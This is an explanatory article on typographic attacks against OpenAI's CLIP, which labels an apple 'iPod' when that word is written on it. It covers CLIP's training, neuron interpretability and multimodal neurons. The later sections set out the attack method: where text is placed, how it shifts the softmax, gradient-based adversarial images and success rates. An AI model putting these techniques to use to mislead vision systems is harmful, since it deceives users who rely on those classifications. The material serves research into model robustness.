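# Typographic attacks on CLIP and whether its multimodal neurons predicted them

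## CLIP and how researchers look inside it

In March 2021, researchers at OpenAI reported that CLIP, the company's model for matching images with text, could easily be misled by sticking a written word on an object. When they put a label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified it as an iPod. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) covers the attack briefly and is mostly about the inside of the model. It describes neurons, single units of the network, that respond to the same concept in a photograph, in a drawing and as a written word. The two findings fit together so well that the researchers seem to have predicted the attack by examining the neurons. Whether they did depends on what CLIP computes when it classifies a picture, and on how much examining one of its neurons can reveal.

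### Two encoders and one space

OpenAI announced CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, in January 2021. Most image classifiers of the time learned from pictures that people had labelled by hand. More than 25,000 workers sorted the 14 million images in ImageNet, the best-known collection, into 22,000 categories, and a model trained on its standard benchmark can choose only among that benchmark's 1,000 categories. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) describes how CLIP's developers instead used the text that already accompanies pictures on the internet, collecting 400 million pairs of images and captions.

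CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and a text encoder turns a piece of text into a vector of the same length. Because the lengths agree, the two vectors lie in one space and a program can compare them directly. CLIP's measure of agreement is the cosine similarity, which Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, define as the dot product of the two vectors (multiply the matching entries and add up the results) divided by the product of their lengths. If $u$ is the vector of an image $I$ and $v$ the vector of a text $t$, then

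$$\mathrm{sim}(I,t)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Their lengths cancel out, so only their directions affect it.

Training sets the directions. CLIP receives a batch of $N$ images together with their $N$ captions and computes the similarity of every image to every caption, $N^2$ values in all, of which only $N$ belong to true pairs. The training objective rewards a high similarity for the true pairs and a low one for the mismatches:

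$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s\,\mathrm{sim}(I_i,t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s\,\mathrm{sim}(I_i,t_j)}}+\log\frac{e^{s\,\mathrm{sim}(I_i,t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s\,\mathrm{sim}(I_j,t_i)}}\right]$$

The first term trains CLIP to pick the caption that goes with a given image, and the second to pick the image that goes with a given caption. CLIP also learns the scale $s$, which is capped at 100. The training is "contrastive" because a caption only has to suit its own image better than the other captions in the batch do, even if it describes the image poorly. OpenAI made this harder by using large batches. Its announcement, *CLIP*, describes the task as finding the one right text among 32,768.

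CLIP's training does not specify which parts of a picture the image encoder should use. Any feature of the image that helps pick out the right caption lowers the loss, whether it is the shape of a dog or the lettering on a shop front. The announcement mentions reading text in images as one of the skills CLIP learned this way.

### Classifying from a list of descriptions

A trained CLIP can sort images into classes on which it has had no specific training. This is zero-shot classification. The user writes a short description for each class, usually by putting the class name into a template such as "a photo of a dog", and the text encoder turns each description into a vector. CLIP then compares the image with all of them. If $t_1,\dots,t_K$ are the descriptions, the probability of class $j$ is

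$$p(j\mid I)=\frac{e^{100\,\mathrm{sim}(I,t_j)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{100\,\mathrm{sim}(I,t_k)}}$$

The operation that turns the scaled similarities into probabilities is the softmax, and the answer is the class with the highest value.

Because the formula multiplies similarities by 100, the ratio between the probabilities of two classes is $e$ raised to 100 times the difference between their similarities. A lead of 0.01 makes a class 2.7 times as probable as its rival, and a lead of 0.05 makes it about 148 times as probable. OpenAI's published code for CLIP includes an example in which the model chooses among 100 class names for a small picture and gives 65.3% to "snake" and 12.3% to "turtle". The similarities behind those two percentages differ by less than 0.02, so a slight turn of the image vector is enough to produce a different answer that looks just as decisive.

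The probabilities also have to add up to one over the list of labels the user supplied, so CLIP can't answer "none of these" unless the user includes that option. Radford and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP is "limited to choosing from only those concepts" in the list. In one experiment, they had CLIP sort photographs of faces using a list that combined labels for race with a few offensive ones such as "criminal" and "animal". CLIP put about 32.3% of the pictures of people aged 20 or under in the offensive categories. When they added the class "child" to the list, without changing the pictures or the model, the figure fell to about 8.7%.

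So a zero-shot answer is a ranking of the descriptions CLIP is given. A probability of 95% for "iPod" means that this description matched the image better than the others by a large enough margin, not that it matched well. CLIP can call an apple an iPod only if "iPod" is on the list, as it is in ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is another way to classify images with CLIP, and the 2021 experiments used both methods. The probe does not use the text encoder. The researcher freezes the image encoder, runs a large set of labelled images through it and records the activations. She then fits a simple classifier to these activations, usually a logistic regression, which learns one weight per class for each number in the activation vector. A class's score is the weighted sum of those numbers.

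A linear probe and CLIP's zero-shot classifier both score a class with a weighted sum over the image vector, which the zero-shot classifier first scales to length one. The probe learns its weights from labelled examples of the exact classes in question, while the zero-shot classifier uses the numbers in the text vector for a phrase. On ImageNet, Radford and colleagues' best model reached 76.2% accuracy zero-shot and 85.4% with a linear probe. Across seven other datasets that test robustness, however, the probe did no better on average than the zero-shot classifier.

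Probes are also useful for finding out what a network's units contribute. Goh and colleagues fitted a sparse probe on CLIP's neurons for the ImageNet classes. The fitting procedure forced nearly all weights to zero, leaving each class with only three neurons on average. The right class was among the probe's five best guesses 56.4% of the time, which is poor by the standards of the field but high for a classifier with so few weights. A person can read all the weights and see which neurons count as evidence for each class.

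Goh and colleagues tested typographic attacks against linear probes as well as the zero-shot classifier. If the attacks had worked only on the zero-shot classifier, the obvious explanation would have been that it compares images with written class names. A linear probe on ImageNet doesn't use class names, so if text in the picture misleads it, the effect must already be present in the image encoder's output.

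### Neurons and activations

OpenAI trained CLIP models of several sizes and with two kinds of image encoder. The neuron study concentrated on RN50x4, a mid-sized model whose image encoder is a scaled-up ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. This kind of network passes an image through many layers, each of which applies small filters at every position of the previous layer's output. The last convolutional layer's output is a coarse grid covering the image. Each neuron in that layer has an activation at every grid position, a number that depends on what the image shows in and around that place. Goh and colleagues examined the roughly 2,560 neurons in this layer.

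A final step, attention pooling, combines the grid into a single vector. For each position it computes how much weight that position should get, takes the weighted sum, and maps the result into the space that images share with captions. Bu and Gandelsman show that one can write the outcome as a plain sum over the neurons,

$$u=\sum_{n} r^{n}(I)$$

where $u$ is again the vector of image $I$ and $r^n(I)$ is what neuron $n$ contributes to it. Each contribution is itself a vector in the shared space, so one can compare it with text. In a larger CLIP model of the same type, RN50x16, they found a neuron that is most active on pictures of butterflies, and when they broke its contribution down into English words, "wings" and "butterfly" carried the largest weights. When that neuron fires, it pushes the image vector towards captions about butterflies, and the similarity to those captions rises.

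Activation size has no natural unit, so Goh and colleagues report it in standard deviations from zero, measured over the dataset. These figures can mislead readers who expect a bell curve, because neurons produce far more extreme values than a normal distribution would, including activations above 30 standard deviations.

### Finding out what a neuron responds to

A network's neurons are not labeled, so researchers have to work out what makes each one fire. Goh and colleagues used three tests to do this.

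Feature visualization generates an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes the procedure, which starts from random noise. A program calculates whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would raise the neuron's activation, changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that would, and repeats. Without further constraints, this produces fine-grained static that activates the neuron but doesn't resemble anything. To get a legible picture, researchers penalise the static, or shift and rotate the image a little between steps so that only robust patterns survive. The method is attractive because it separates the features that activate the neuron from those that merely tend to appear alongside them in photographs.

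Feature visualization usually yields one extreme example, though a neuron may respond to several quite different things. This was a serious problem for CLIP, since the neurons of interest respond to both faces and lettering. Goh and colleagues devised a variant, faceted feature visualization, which steers the process towards a chosen theme. They train a small probe on the network's lower layers to recognise, say, images of text, and add the probe's score to the quantity being maximised. The resulting image shows what the neuron responds to most strongly in the form of text. The researchers still had trouble getting feature visualization to work on the largest CLIP models and could not explain why.

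Researchers disagree about how far to trust such pictures. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) added a few units to an ordinary image classifier so that a neuron which responded to feathers in real photographs produced a doughnut under feature visualization. Doing this to the whole last layer lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. This was deliberate manipulation, which nobody suspects in CLIP. More troubling is their finding that in normal networks, too, feature visualizations and natural images activate largely different units as they pass through the layers. They still consider the method useful. But a feature visualization is best taken as a guess about the neuron, to be checked against real images.

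Dataset examples are the real images that activate a neuron most, found by running a large collection through the network. They are the sort of input the model receives in practice, but a photograph contains many things, and it is often unclear which of them activated the neuron. *Feature Visualization* describes a neuron that seemed to detect dogs' heads. Further visualizations suggested that it responded to the texture of fur, and the dataset examples supported this, since they included a spoon of much the same colour and texture. The top-ranked images can also mislead because, according to the survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), the customary top nine may represent just one of the several kinds of thing a neuron responds to. For some neurons, Goh and colleagues also sampled images from the whole range of activation, and a person sorted them into categories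 without knowing how strongly each had activated the neuron. This gives a good idea of what a strong activation indicates but is less informative about how many relevant images the neuron misses.

The remaining test applies only to networks that have learned something about writing. The researcher renders English words as images, feeds them to the image encoder, and lists the words that activate the neuron most. The text encoder isn't used, so any response must come from the shapes of the letters as pixels. Each image contains only a word on a plain background, which avoids the ambiguity of photographs. But when Goh and colleagues compared whole patterns of activation, they found that two words could have a cosine similarity of about 0.98 largely because both were black text on white. They subtracted the average over 10,000 words to remove this effect.

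Much of this work was laborious in 2021, and researchers have since automated parts of it. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) lists several systems that write plain-language descriptions of neurons, including MAIA, an agent that runs its own experiments on a neuron.

### From a neuron to an answer

All three tests concern the input side. They can establish that a neuron fires for a fruit and for the fruit's written name, and leave open what the firing does to the classification. For that one needs the weights that lead from the neuron to the answer. In a sparse linear probe they are there to read. For zero-shot classification Goh and colleagues used an approximation that ignores where in the picture things are:

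$$\mathrm{logit}\approx\frac{x_{\text{img}}^{T}\,W\,x_{\text{text}}}{\|x_{\text{img}}\|\;\|x_{\text{text}}\|}$$

The logit is a class's score before the softmax, $x_{\text{img}}$ holds the neurons' activations, $x_{\text{text}}$ is the vector for the class description, and $W$ is a fixed table of weights. For any description, $Wx_{\text{text}}$ gives a weight for every neuron. Goh and colleagues call the approximation "somewhat extreme", and they checked it for one group of neurons, those that respond to emotions. They fed the model a blank image, artificially raised the activation of the neuron with the largest weight for a given emotion word, and confirmed that the word's score went up.

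With both pieces of information, a researcher could in principle work out that a written word will raise the score of the matching class. Predicting that the label's class will outscore the apple's also requires knowing how much the word raises its class's score compared with how much the fruit behind it raises its own. None of the three tests measures this, because each covers one neuron at a time and the rendered words appear on an empty background.

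## What a multimodal neuron is

Goh and colleagues use the term "multimodal neuron" for a neuron in CLIP's image encoder that responds to a concept in photographs, in drawings and as written words. They found such neurons in the encoder's last convolutional layer, where feature visualization, dataset examples and rendered words all indicated the same subject for a given neuron. The written words are part of the picture, so they reach the neuron as pixels, as a face or a tree would.

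CLIP also connects pictures with words by matching image vectors to caption vectors. Goh and colleagues mention this as another possible kind of multimodality but consider it less interesting, because CLIP is trained directly to do it. The loss rewards placing a photograph of a spider close to the caption "a spider", but it has no term that rewards a photograph of a spider and a photograph of the word "spider" for activating the same neuron.

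They explain only informally why such neurons form anyway. Networks trained on language develop features for topics, which group related words together. To produce image vectors that match vectors built from these features, the image encoder needs visual counterparts. The contrastive loss doesn't seem essential. CLIP's developers gave the team an earlier version trained to predict captions word by word, and its features looked much the same.

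### The Halle Berry neuron

The idea comes from neuroscience. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from the medial temporal lobe, a part of the brain involved in memory, in eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find where their seizures began. Each patient first looked at about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. Later the team showed them three to eight different views of whatever had produced a response.

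One neuron in a patient's hippocampus fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, and pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, but not for other people in that costume. It also fired for her written name alone. A face and a written name have almost no visual features in common, so the neuron seemed to respond to who the person was. In another patient, some cells fired for the Sydney Opera House, its written name, and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the opera house.

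Such cells were rare. The team recorded 993 units, each a single cell or a few cells that the electrode could not separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, 51 to varied views of the same subject, and eight to both a person or object and its written name.

### Spider-Man and finance

Goh and colleagues present neuron 244 of RN50x4 as the counterpart to the Halle Berry neuron. For contrast, they include a person-detecting neuron, number 483, from Inception v1, an older image classifier.

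| | Halle Berry neuron (human) | Neuron 244 (CLIP RN50x4) | Neuron 483 (Inception v1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Halle Berry, also in costume | Spider-Man in costume, spiders | Human faces |
| Drawings | Sketches of Halle Berry | Comics and drawings of Spider-Man, spider icons | No significant response to drawn faces |
| Written words | "Halle Berry" | "spider" and others | No significant response |

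The Inception neuron detects faces only as they look in photographs, while neuron 244 responds to Spider-Man in costume, spiders, spider icons and the word "spider". It also responds to Spider-Man's civilian identity, Peter Parker, and to other heroes and villains from the films and comics. So "Spider-Man neuron" is a label people chose for a cluster of associated things, and "spider neuron" would have fit nearly as well.

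The finance neuron, number 1330, is more useful for understanding typographic attacks. OpenAI reports that it responds to pictures of piggy banks and to the string "$$$". Goh and colleagues describe what is presumably the same unit as also responding to the words "price" and "cheap". These strings all relate to money, but none of them names a piggy bank. So when the team found that writing dollar signs on a picture of a dog could make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank, CLIP could not have been reading the name of the class.

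### Neighbouring kinds of neuron

Neuroscientists have long debated whether the brain contains a "grandmother neuron", a hypothetical cell that responds only to one complex thing, such as a person's grandmother. Quian Quiroga's *Gnostic cells in the 21st century* connects the idea with several older proposals, including William James's "pontifical" cells and Jerzy Konorski's "gnostic" cells. The 2005 recordings don't establish that such cells exist, and Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not claim that they do. Some of the units they recorded responded to more than one person. They also had only half an hour with a patient, enough time to show a small fraction of the things a person knows, so finding any pictures that a cell responded to suggests that it responds to many. According to Discover (2009), Quian Quiroga estimated that each neuron responds to a few dozen images.

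CLIP's neurons fit the grandmother-cell idea no better. A Barack Obama neuron also fires, more weakly, for Michelle Obama, and a morning neuron fires for pictures of breakfast. The best-studied case is the Donald Trump neuron, which Goh and colleagues found in every CLIP model they examined. They labelled about 650 images by hand and found that more than 90% of those activating the neuron above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. At lower levels it responded to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. Most people CLIP can recognise have no neuron of their own, and CLIP represents them with a combination of neurons. Goh and colleagues avoid the term "concept neuron", which neuroscientists sometimes use, because it might encourage readers to overinterpret. They compare the neurons to topic features in language models.

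A multimodal neuron, such as the Spider-Man neuron, responds to one topic in several forms, whereas a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. Inception v1, for example, has a neuron that responds to both cat heads and the fronts of cars, and feature visualization produces images of both. CLIP has polysemantic neurons too, and their subjects are often oddly connected. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which are plainly linked by spelling. Another responds to Christmas and "ass". Goh and colleagues suggest that such "conjoined" neurons may begin with an overlap in one form, here the written one, and then extend to everything associated with each word, though they have not ruled out coincidence. If they are right, the ability to read can make a neuron polysemantic.

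A few neurons respond to spelling regardless of meaning. One detects "-ing", and its activation falls roughly with the number of letters that would have to change to produce "-ing". It still responds when the text is resized or rotated. Goh and colleagues suspect that these neurons help CLIP represent words it can't fully read. They aren't multimodal, because no object or scene corresponds to a string like "-ing".

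The layer as a whole mixes meaning and spelling. The team compared the layer's response vectors for different rendered words. The closest matches for "Xbox" included "Nintendo", "PlayStation" and "Microsoft", but also "Box" and "Lightbox". The closest matches for "France" included "Paris" and also "Pairs".

Multimodal neurons respond to the meaning of written words mostly when the words are in the Latin alphabet. A neuron for positive feelings responds to "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias", and to the Indonesian "Selamat". Arabic, Chinese or Japanese writing activates the neuron for the matching region of the world, but the team found no word in a non-Latin script that activated neurons for its meaning.

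### How many neurons make sense

To estimate how common understandable neurons are, Goh and colleagues hand-sorted a sample of 50 neurons from the final convolutional layer. They judged 76% interpretable, 18% polysemantic but with interpretable parts, and 6% uninterpretable. The 95% confidence interval for the interpretable share is 64% to 88%, or about 1,640 to 2,250 of the layer's 2,560 neurons.

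The interval covers only sampling uncertainty. The people who sorted the neurons had also proposed the interpretations, and the article reports no check by outsiders on this sample. The 76% figure is not the share of multimodal neurons, because a neuron that detects watermarks or a drawing style can be interpretable without responding to any written word.

The team made a rough count of region neurons. They looked for neurons whose five most activating rendered words were all geographical and found 64, or 2.5% of the layer. This count misses neurons that respond to words associated with a region, such as "hockey" for Canada. Allowing for those, they estimated that region neurons make up about 4% of the layer, or up to 8% on a generous definition. The regions that have neurons vary between models. Every CLIP model they examined had a neuron for Australia, but some had none for the United Kingdom.

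### From the neuron to the classification

A neuron that responds to a word in a picture might still have no influence on CLIP's answer. Showing an influence requires evidence of how the neuron's firing affects that answer.

The sparse linear probe supplies some. Its top-five accuracy of 56.4% compares with 0.5% for random guessing among 1,000 classes, and its weights are easy to make sense of. A neuron for birds counts as evidence for bald eagle, magpie, albatross and other birds, and a neuron for string instruments counts towards guitars, violin, cello and banjo. The probe computes

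$$\mathrm{score}_c=b_c+\sum_n w_{cn}\,a_n$$

where $a_n$ is the activation of neuron $n$, $w_{cn}$ is the weight that class $c$ gives it, and $b_c$ is a constant. If someone adds a label to the picture and this changes each activation by $\Delta a_n$, the score changes by

$$\Delta\mathrm{score}_c=\sum_n w_{cn}\,\Delta a_n$$

The sum includes the size of each activation but not its cause. If the probe has learned from photographs that a high value of the finance neuron is good evidence for "piggy bank", dollar signs that raise the neuron's value will also raise the "piggy bank" score. This is how one can reason from multimodal neurons to typographic attacks.

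However, the researchers fitted the probe after CLIP was trained. Its accuracy shows that the neurons carry enough information to identify many classes, but not whether CLIP's own zero-shot classifier uses them in the same way. The bilinear approximation partly answers this question. It replaces the probe's weights with the term $Wx_{\text{text}}$, so the same reasoning applies to the zero-shot classifier.

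Goh and colleagues used the formula in both directions. In one, they searched for the text that would score highest with a given neuron. The search returned garbled phrases containing "crying" for the neuron that responds to crying and phrases about smiles for the happy neuron, though the team picked the examples it showed from a set of 28. In the other, they started with a phrase and worked out which neurons contribute to it. "I feel jealous" came mainly from a neuron for success and one for grumpiness, and "bored" came from the relaxed and grumpy neurons. They tidied these lists of neurons by hand and checked only the leading neuron in each list on a blank image.

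Later work supports this picture with more precise measurements. If the weights depend only on the description, each neuron should push the image vector in one fixed direction, with only the strength varying between images. Bu and Gandelsman tested this by replacing each neuron's contribution with a single direction of its own, scaled for each image. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 70.7% to 66.9% for RN50x16 and from 73.9% to 71.0% for RN50x64, so most of a neuron's contribution lies along one direction. The rest arises because attention pooling has several parallel heads that pass on a neuron's signal differently. Giving each neuron-head pair its own direction restored the full accuracy.

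All this supports the claim that a word that activates a neuron will tend to raise the scores of the classes the neuron counts towards, but not the claim that one of those classes will score highest.

The bilinear formula is exact only if every position in the image has the same representation in the network, because only then do the attention weights not matter. A handwritten label occupies a small part of the image and differs sharply from its surroundings, so its effect on the answer depends on how much attention its positions receive, which the formula leaves out.

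An argument about a single neuron doesn't automatically apply to the whole layer. The finance neuron's activation can't distinguish a piggy bank from a dollar sign, but the layer contains thousands of other neurons, including those that respond to lettering itself. A classifier could in principle give those neurons negative weights and so discount written words. Whether CLIP does this has to be tested, because it can't be determined from the finance neuron alone.

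### A city without a neuron

CLIP is good at telling where a photograph was taken. People at OpenAI ran their own snapshots through it and found that it could often recognise San Francisco, and sometimes the neighbourhood, such as Twin Peaks. They searched for a San Francisco neuron but found none, and they could not break the city down into neurons for simpler ideas like "California" and "city". They concluded that the information was somewhere in the activations, perhaps as a direction (a particular combination of many neurons) or as something more complicated.

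A multimodal neuron is good evidence that CLIP connects a word with a thing, but the lack of one isn't evidence against the connection. A list of CLIP's weaknesses to written words based on its individual neurons would miss every concept stored as a direction across several neurons, as San Francisco seems to be. Researchers now have tools for finding such directions, including the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned features. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek apply it to CLIP in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*.

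One neuron responds to waste containers and to the written words "trash", "waste" and "garbage", so it looks like a clean example of a multimodal neuron, but it also responds to necklaces. ImageNet has classes for both waste container and necklace. If both classes give this neuron a positive weight, writing "trash" on a picture would raise both scores, and which class won would depend on other neurons. The word did push pictures towards "waste container". A researcher who knew only about this neuron would have had reason to expect that, but as much from the meaning of the word as from anything measured in the network.

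### Selectivity and causal effect

Most of the 2021 evidence about individual neurons concerns selectivity, meaning how reliably a neuron fires for its subject and not for others. Several later studies measured how much a neuron affects the output, which is not closely related to its selectivity.

In the master's thesis *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, Bocini (2025) examined ten neurons in the same layer of RN50x4, including the Trump neuron and neurons for Australia, fire, mushrooms and Arabic writing. All ten had a selectivity of 0.999 or higher on a scale from zero to one. To measure each neuron's causal effect, Bocini set its activation to zero and, separately, to twice its original value, and recorded how far the image vector moved relative to its length. The scores ranged from 0.084 for the mushroom neuron to 0.310 for a neuron that responds to fashion models.

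These scores look low next to the perfect selectivity, but Bocini's formula compresses large values. Undoing the compression gives average shifts of about 9% and 37% of the vector's length, which is a lot for one neuron out of 2,560. Neurons that look equally selective by their activations differ about fourfold in how far they move the output. The thesis also gives a correlation of 0.106 between selectivity and causal effect, but this means little because selectivity hardly varied among the neurons Bocini chose. A caption there describes the Arabic neuron as having no causal effect, but its measured score is 0.207. Bocini did not test whether the shift changed the predicted class, and did not use written words for most of the concepts, so the thesis does not test the link to typographic attacks.

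It did test synthetic images made to activate each neuron as strongly as possible. For the Trump neuron, these produced the highest activations of all, but none of the human raters recognised Trump in them.

Oikarinen and Weng's *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* identifies another weakness of judging neurons by their strongest responses: the highest range of activations accounts for only a very small part of a neuron's causal effect, and the inputs that cause weaker activations are often quite different. In the 2021 article, for example, a neuron that Goh and colleagues associate with East Africa responds most strongly to flags, country names and similar symbols. Its medium-strength responses, which are far more common, are mainly to people's ethnicity. Someone who looked only at the top images would call it a neuron for national symbols, which would misdescribe most of the cases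 in which it affects CLIP's output.

Single neurons are even harder to assess in CLIP models whose image encoder is a transformer. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, found that many neurons encode the same concept, so when one is removed, the others compensate. They therefore traced only the part of each neuron's influence that flows through later attention layers straight to the output. For any given neuron, this effect was significant in fewer than 2% of images. The neurons were also generally polysemantic. For example, one contributed to "yacht", "motorhome" and "cabriolet".

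The neurons that mattered in that study are in the late layers of a different type of network, and more attention layers follow them. In RN50x4, only attention pooling follows the last layer, so the findings may not carry over to it. But redundancy could matter in RN50x4 too. If several neurons respond to money, the finance neuron is only one contributor, and a written dollar sign may affect the answer through neurons that nobody has examined.

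OpenAI published its feature visualizations and dataset examples in an online catalogue called Microscope, which Bocini reports is no longer available, so the original examples are now harder to check. Bocini's thesis includes a rebuilt version covering all 2,560 neurons of the layer, with the 100 ImageNet images that activate each one most.

### The same term in other models

Goh and colleagues found multimodal neurons in CLIP models of every size they studied and thought that earlier networks might contain some that nobody had noticed. The term has since gained a second meaning. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) connected GPT-J, a language model trained only on text, to an image encoder through a single trained layer so that GPT-J could write captions. They scored each of the language model's neurons by how much it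 contributed to the caption, then decoded which words it promoted. They call a neuron multimodal if it turns a visual concept into related words. Changing these neurons systematically changed the captions.

Both *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers* (2023) and *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) use this name for the GPT-J neurons. These neurons pass the causal test by construction, because the researchers found them by their effect on the output. The definition does not require them to respond to words written inside a picture, which is the property that matters for typographic attacks.

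## What a typographic attack is, and the first experiments

A typographic attack places readable text in a picture, or in a scene being photographed, so that a model answers according to the text. The words are the attack text, and the wrong class the attacker wants is the target class. The two can match, as with "iPod" on the apple, or differ, as with dollar signs and "piggy bank". *SCAM* (2025), which presents photographs of objects with handwritten notes on them, gives the example of a clock that a model classifies as a taxi once the word "taxi" appears in the image. Its definition covers phrases such as "no left turn" as well as single words. It also counts the new answer as an incorrect prediction, as Goh and colleagues do, though some early readers of their 2021 article doubted that CLIP was making a mistake.

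### How it differs from earlier attacks

By 2021 researchers knew several ways to fool an image classifier, and most of them required a good deal of calculation. In the classic version, the attacker changes a picture so slightly that a person can't see the difference. She needs a copy of the model. A program then adjusts the pixels step by step, as in feature visualization, but it starts from a real photograph and raises the probability of the target class until the answer changes. If $I$ is the image, $t$ the target class and $\eta$ the size of the step, each round computes

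$$I\leftarrow I+\eta\,\nabla_I\,p(t\mid I)$$

where the gradient $\nabla_I\,p(t\mid I)$ lists how much a small change to each pixel would affect that probability.

Stanislav Fort, a machine-learning researcher, made adversarial images for CLIP about a week after OpenAI announced the model. In his post, *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime*, he reports that they were very easy to make, typically taking fewer than 100 steps. He also found that they kept fooling CLIP when he described the target class in other, related words.

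Two other kinds of attack work on physical objects. An adversarial patch is a sticker with a computed pattern that makes a classifier label whatever carries it as, for example, a toaster. Other researchers computed a pattern for the whole surface of an object, such as a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle from many angles. A person can see the patch and the turtle, but nothing about them suggests a toaster or a rifle, whereas in a typographic attack a person can see what the attacker is trying to do.

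Goh and colleagues consider typographic attacks both weaker and stronger than adversarial patches and 3D objects. They are weaker because they fail on most classifiers. In practice, they work only if the model can read and what it reads affects its answer, though the article describes this condition in terms of multimodal neurons. In *Reading Isn't Believing*, Noever and Miller Noever (2021) gave a decorated drawing of the word "spider" to ResNeXt, a classifier trained only on images. It responded to the outlines of the letters and guessed "sunglass" and "loupe", with low confidence.

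They are stronger because the attacker needs no program, no gradients and no access to the model. The attacker only has to know that the model responds to text in images, and to guess a word that will push it towards one of its classes. Goh and colleagues remark that this puts the attack within reach of six-year-olds. Access to the model can still help someone choose the text, and Goh and colleagues used theirs extensively to do so.

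### How a label changes the answer

A label works by moving the image vector towards the wrong description. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the user's list has two entries, "Granny Smith" and "iPod", and a photograph of a bare apple has a similarity of 0.27 to the first and 0.24 to the second. With CLIP's scale of 100, the probability of the apple is

$$p(\text{apple})=\frac{e^{27}}{e^{27}+e^{24}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-3}}\approx 0.95$$

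Now someone tapes a note reading "iPod" to the fruit, and the similarities become 0.26 and 0.32. The probability of the iPod is

$$p(\text{iPod})=\frac{e^{32}}{e^{32}+e^{26}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-6}}\approx 0.998$$

In this example the image still matches the apple description almost as well as before. The answer changes because the image's similarity to the other description rose by 0.08, and the softmax turns the resulting lead of 0.06 into a probability close to 1.

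More generally, let $s_a$ and $s_t$ be the similarities to the true class and the target class before the attack, and let $\Delta_a$ and $\Delta_t$ be the amounts by which the text changes them. The target overtakes the true class when

$$\Delta_t-\Delta_a>s_a-s_t$$

The right-hand side is the real object's initial lead, 0.03 here, and the left-hand side is the net push from the text, 0.09. A push of 0.09 multiplies the odds by $e^{9}$, or about 8,100, which takes them from 20 to 1 against the iPod to about 400 to 1 in its favour. A larger initial lead takes a stronger push to overcome, so the same word can change CLIP's label for one photograph but not another.

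With ImageNet's 1,000 classes the contrast can be even sharper, and the wrong answer can get a much higher probability than the right one did. Suppose the example has 998 more classes, each with a similarity of 0.20 to both photographs. The bare apple is now classified as an apple with a probability of only about 51%, because the added classes together take almost half of the total. The labelled apple is still classified as an iPod, at about 99.1%.

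### Mislabelled objects

In the first experiment that Goh and colleagues describe, they attached false labels by hand to several common objects and looked at how CLIP classified the photographs among the ImageNet classes. The labels often changed the answer. The best-known case is the apple labeled "iPod", a result they obtained with the zero-shot classifier. Gizmodo noted at the time that CLIP was more confident of its answer with the label on than without it, as in the invented example.

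OpenAI published the apple alongside pictures with typed text laid over them. Besides the dog with dollar signs, VICE's *ultra sophisticated computer vision defeated by pen and paper* lists a chainsaw, horse chestnuts and a vaulted ceiling. It reports that CLIP answered "piggy bank" every time the dollar signs appeared, which is true of the pictures OpenAI chose to show. But when the researchers measured the attacks' success rates on a large set of images, dollar signs were the weakest of the four attacks with a rate in their table.

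Goh and colleagues call their photographs of labelled objects a proof of concept. To measure how often the attack worked, they needed many more images than they could make by labelling objects by hand, so they automated the test.

### The automated test

A program wrote the attack text on every image eight times, in the same style of lettering and at the same eight positions, which the team picked arbitrarily. In one of the article's examples, a photograph of a chihuahua, CLIP's top answer without text was "Chihuahua" at 17.5%, followed by eight other dog breeds. With "pizza" written across the picture, the top answer was "pizza" at 83.7%, and "Chihuahua" fell to 1.5%. Pretzel and broccoli ranked above every breed except the chihuahua, so the word seems to have made CLIP favour food in general as well as pizza. In another example, with "iPod" written on a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod"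 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%.

The team ran the test on 1,000 images from ImageNet's validation set, which is the part of the collection that researchers keep for testing. Without any added text, the model classified 74.2% of them correctly. An attack counted as a success if the target class became the most probable one, unless the model had already given that answer for the clean image. These are the rates for RN50x4 with a linear probe:

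| Attack text | Target class | How the team found the text | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | waste container | examining neurons | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| "shark" | great white shark | searching class names | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | examining neurons | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | examining neurons | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The share of pixels changed is averaged over the images and counts any change to a pixel, however small. An imperceptible perturbation would score close to 100%, because it alters nearly every pixel slightly. Text makes large changes to a small number of pixels.

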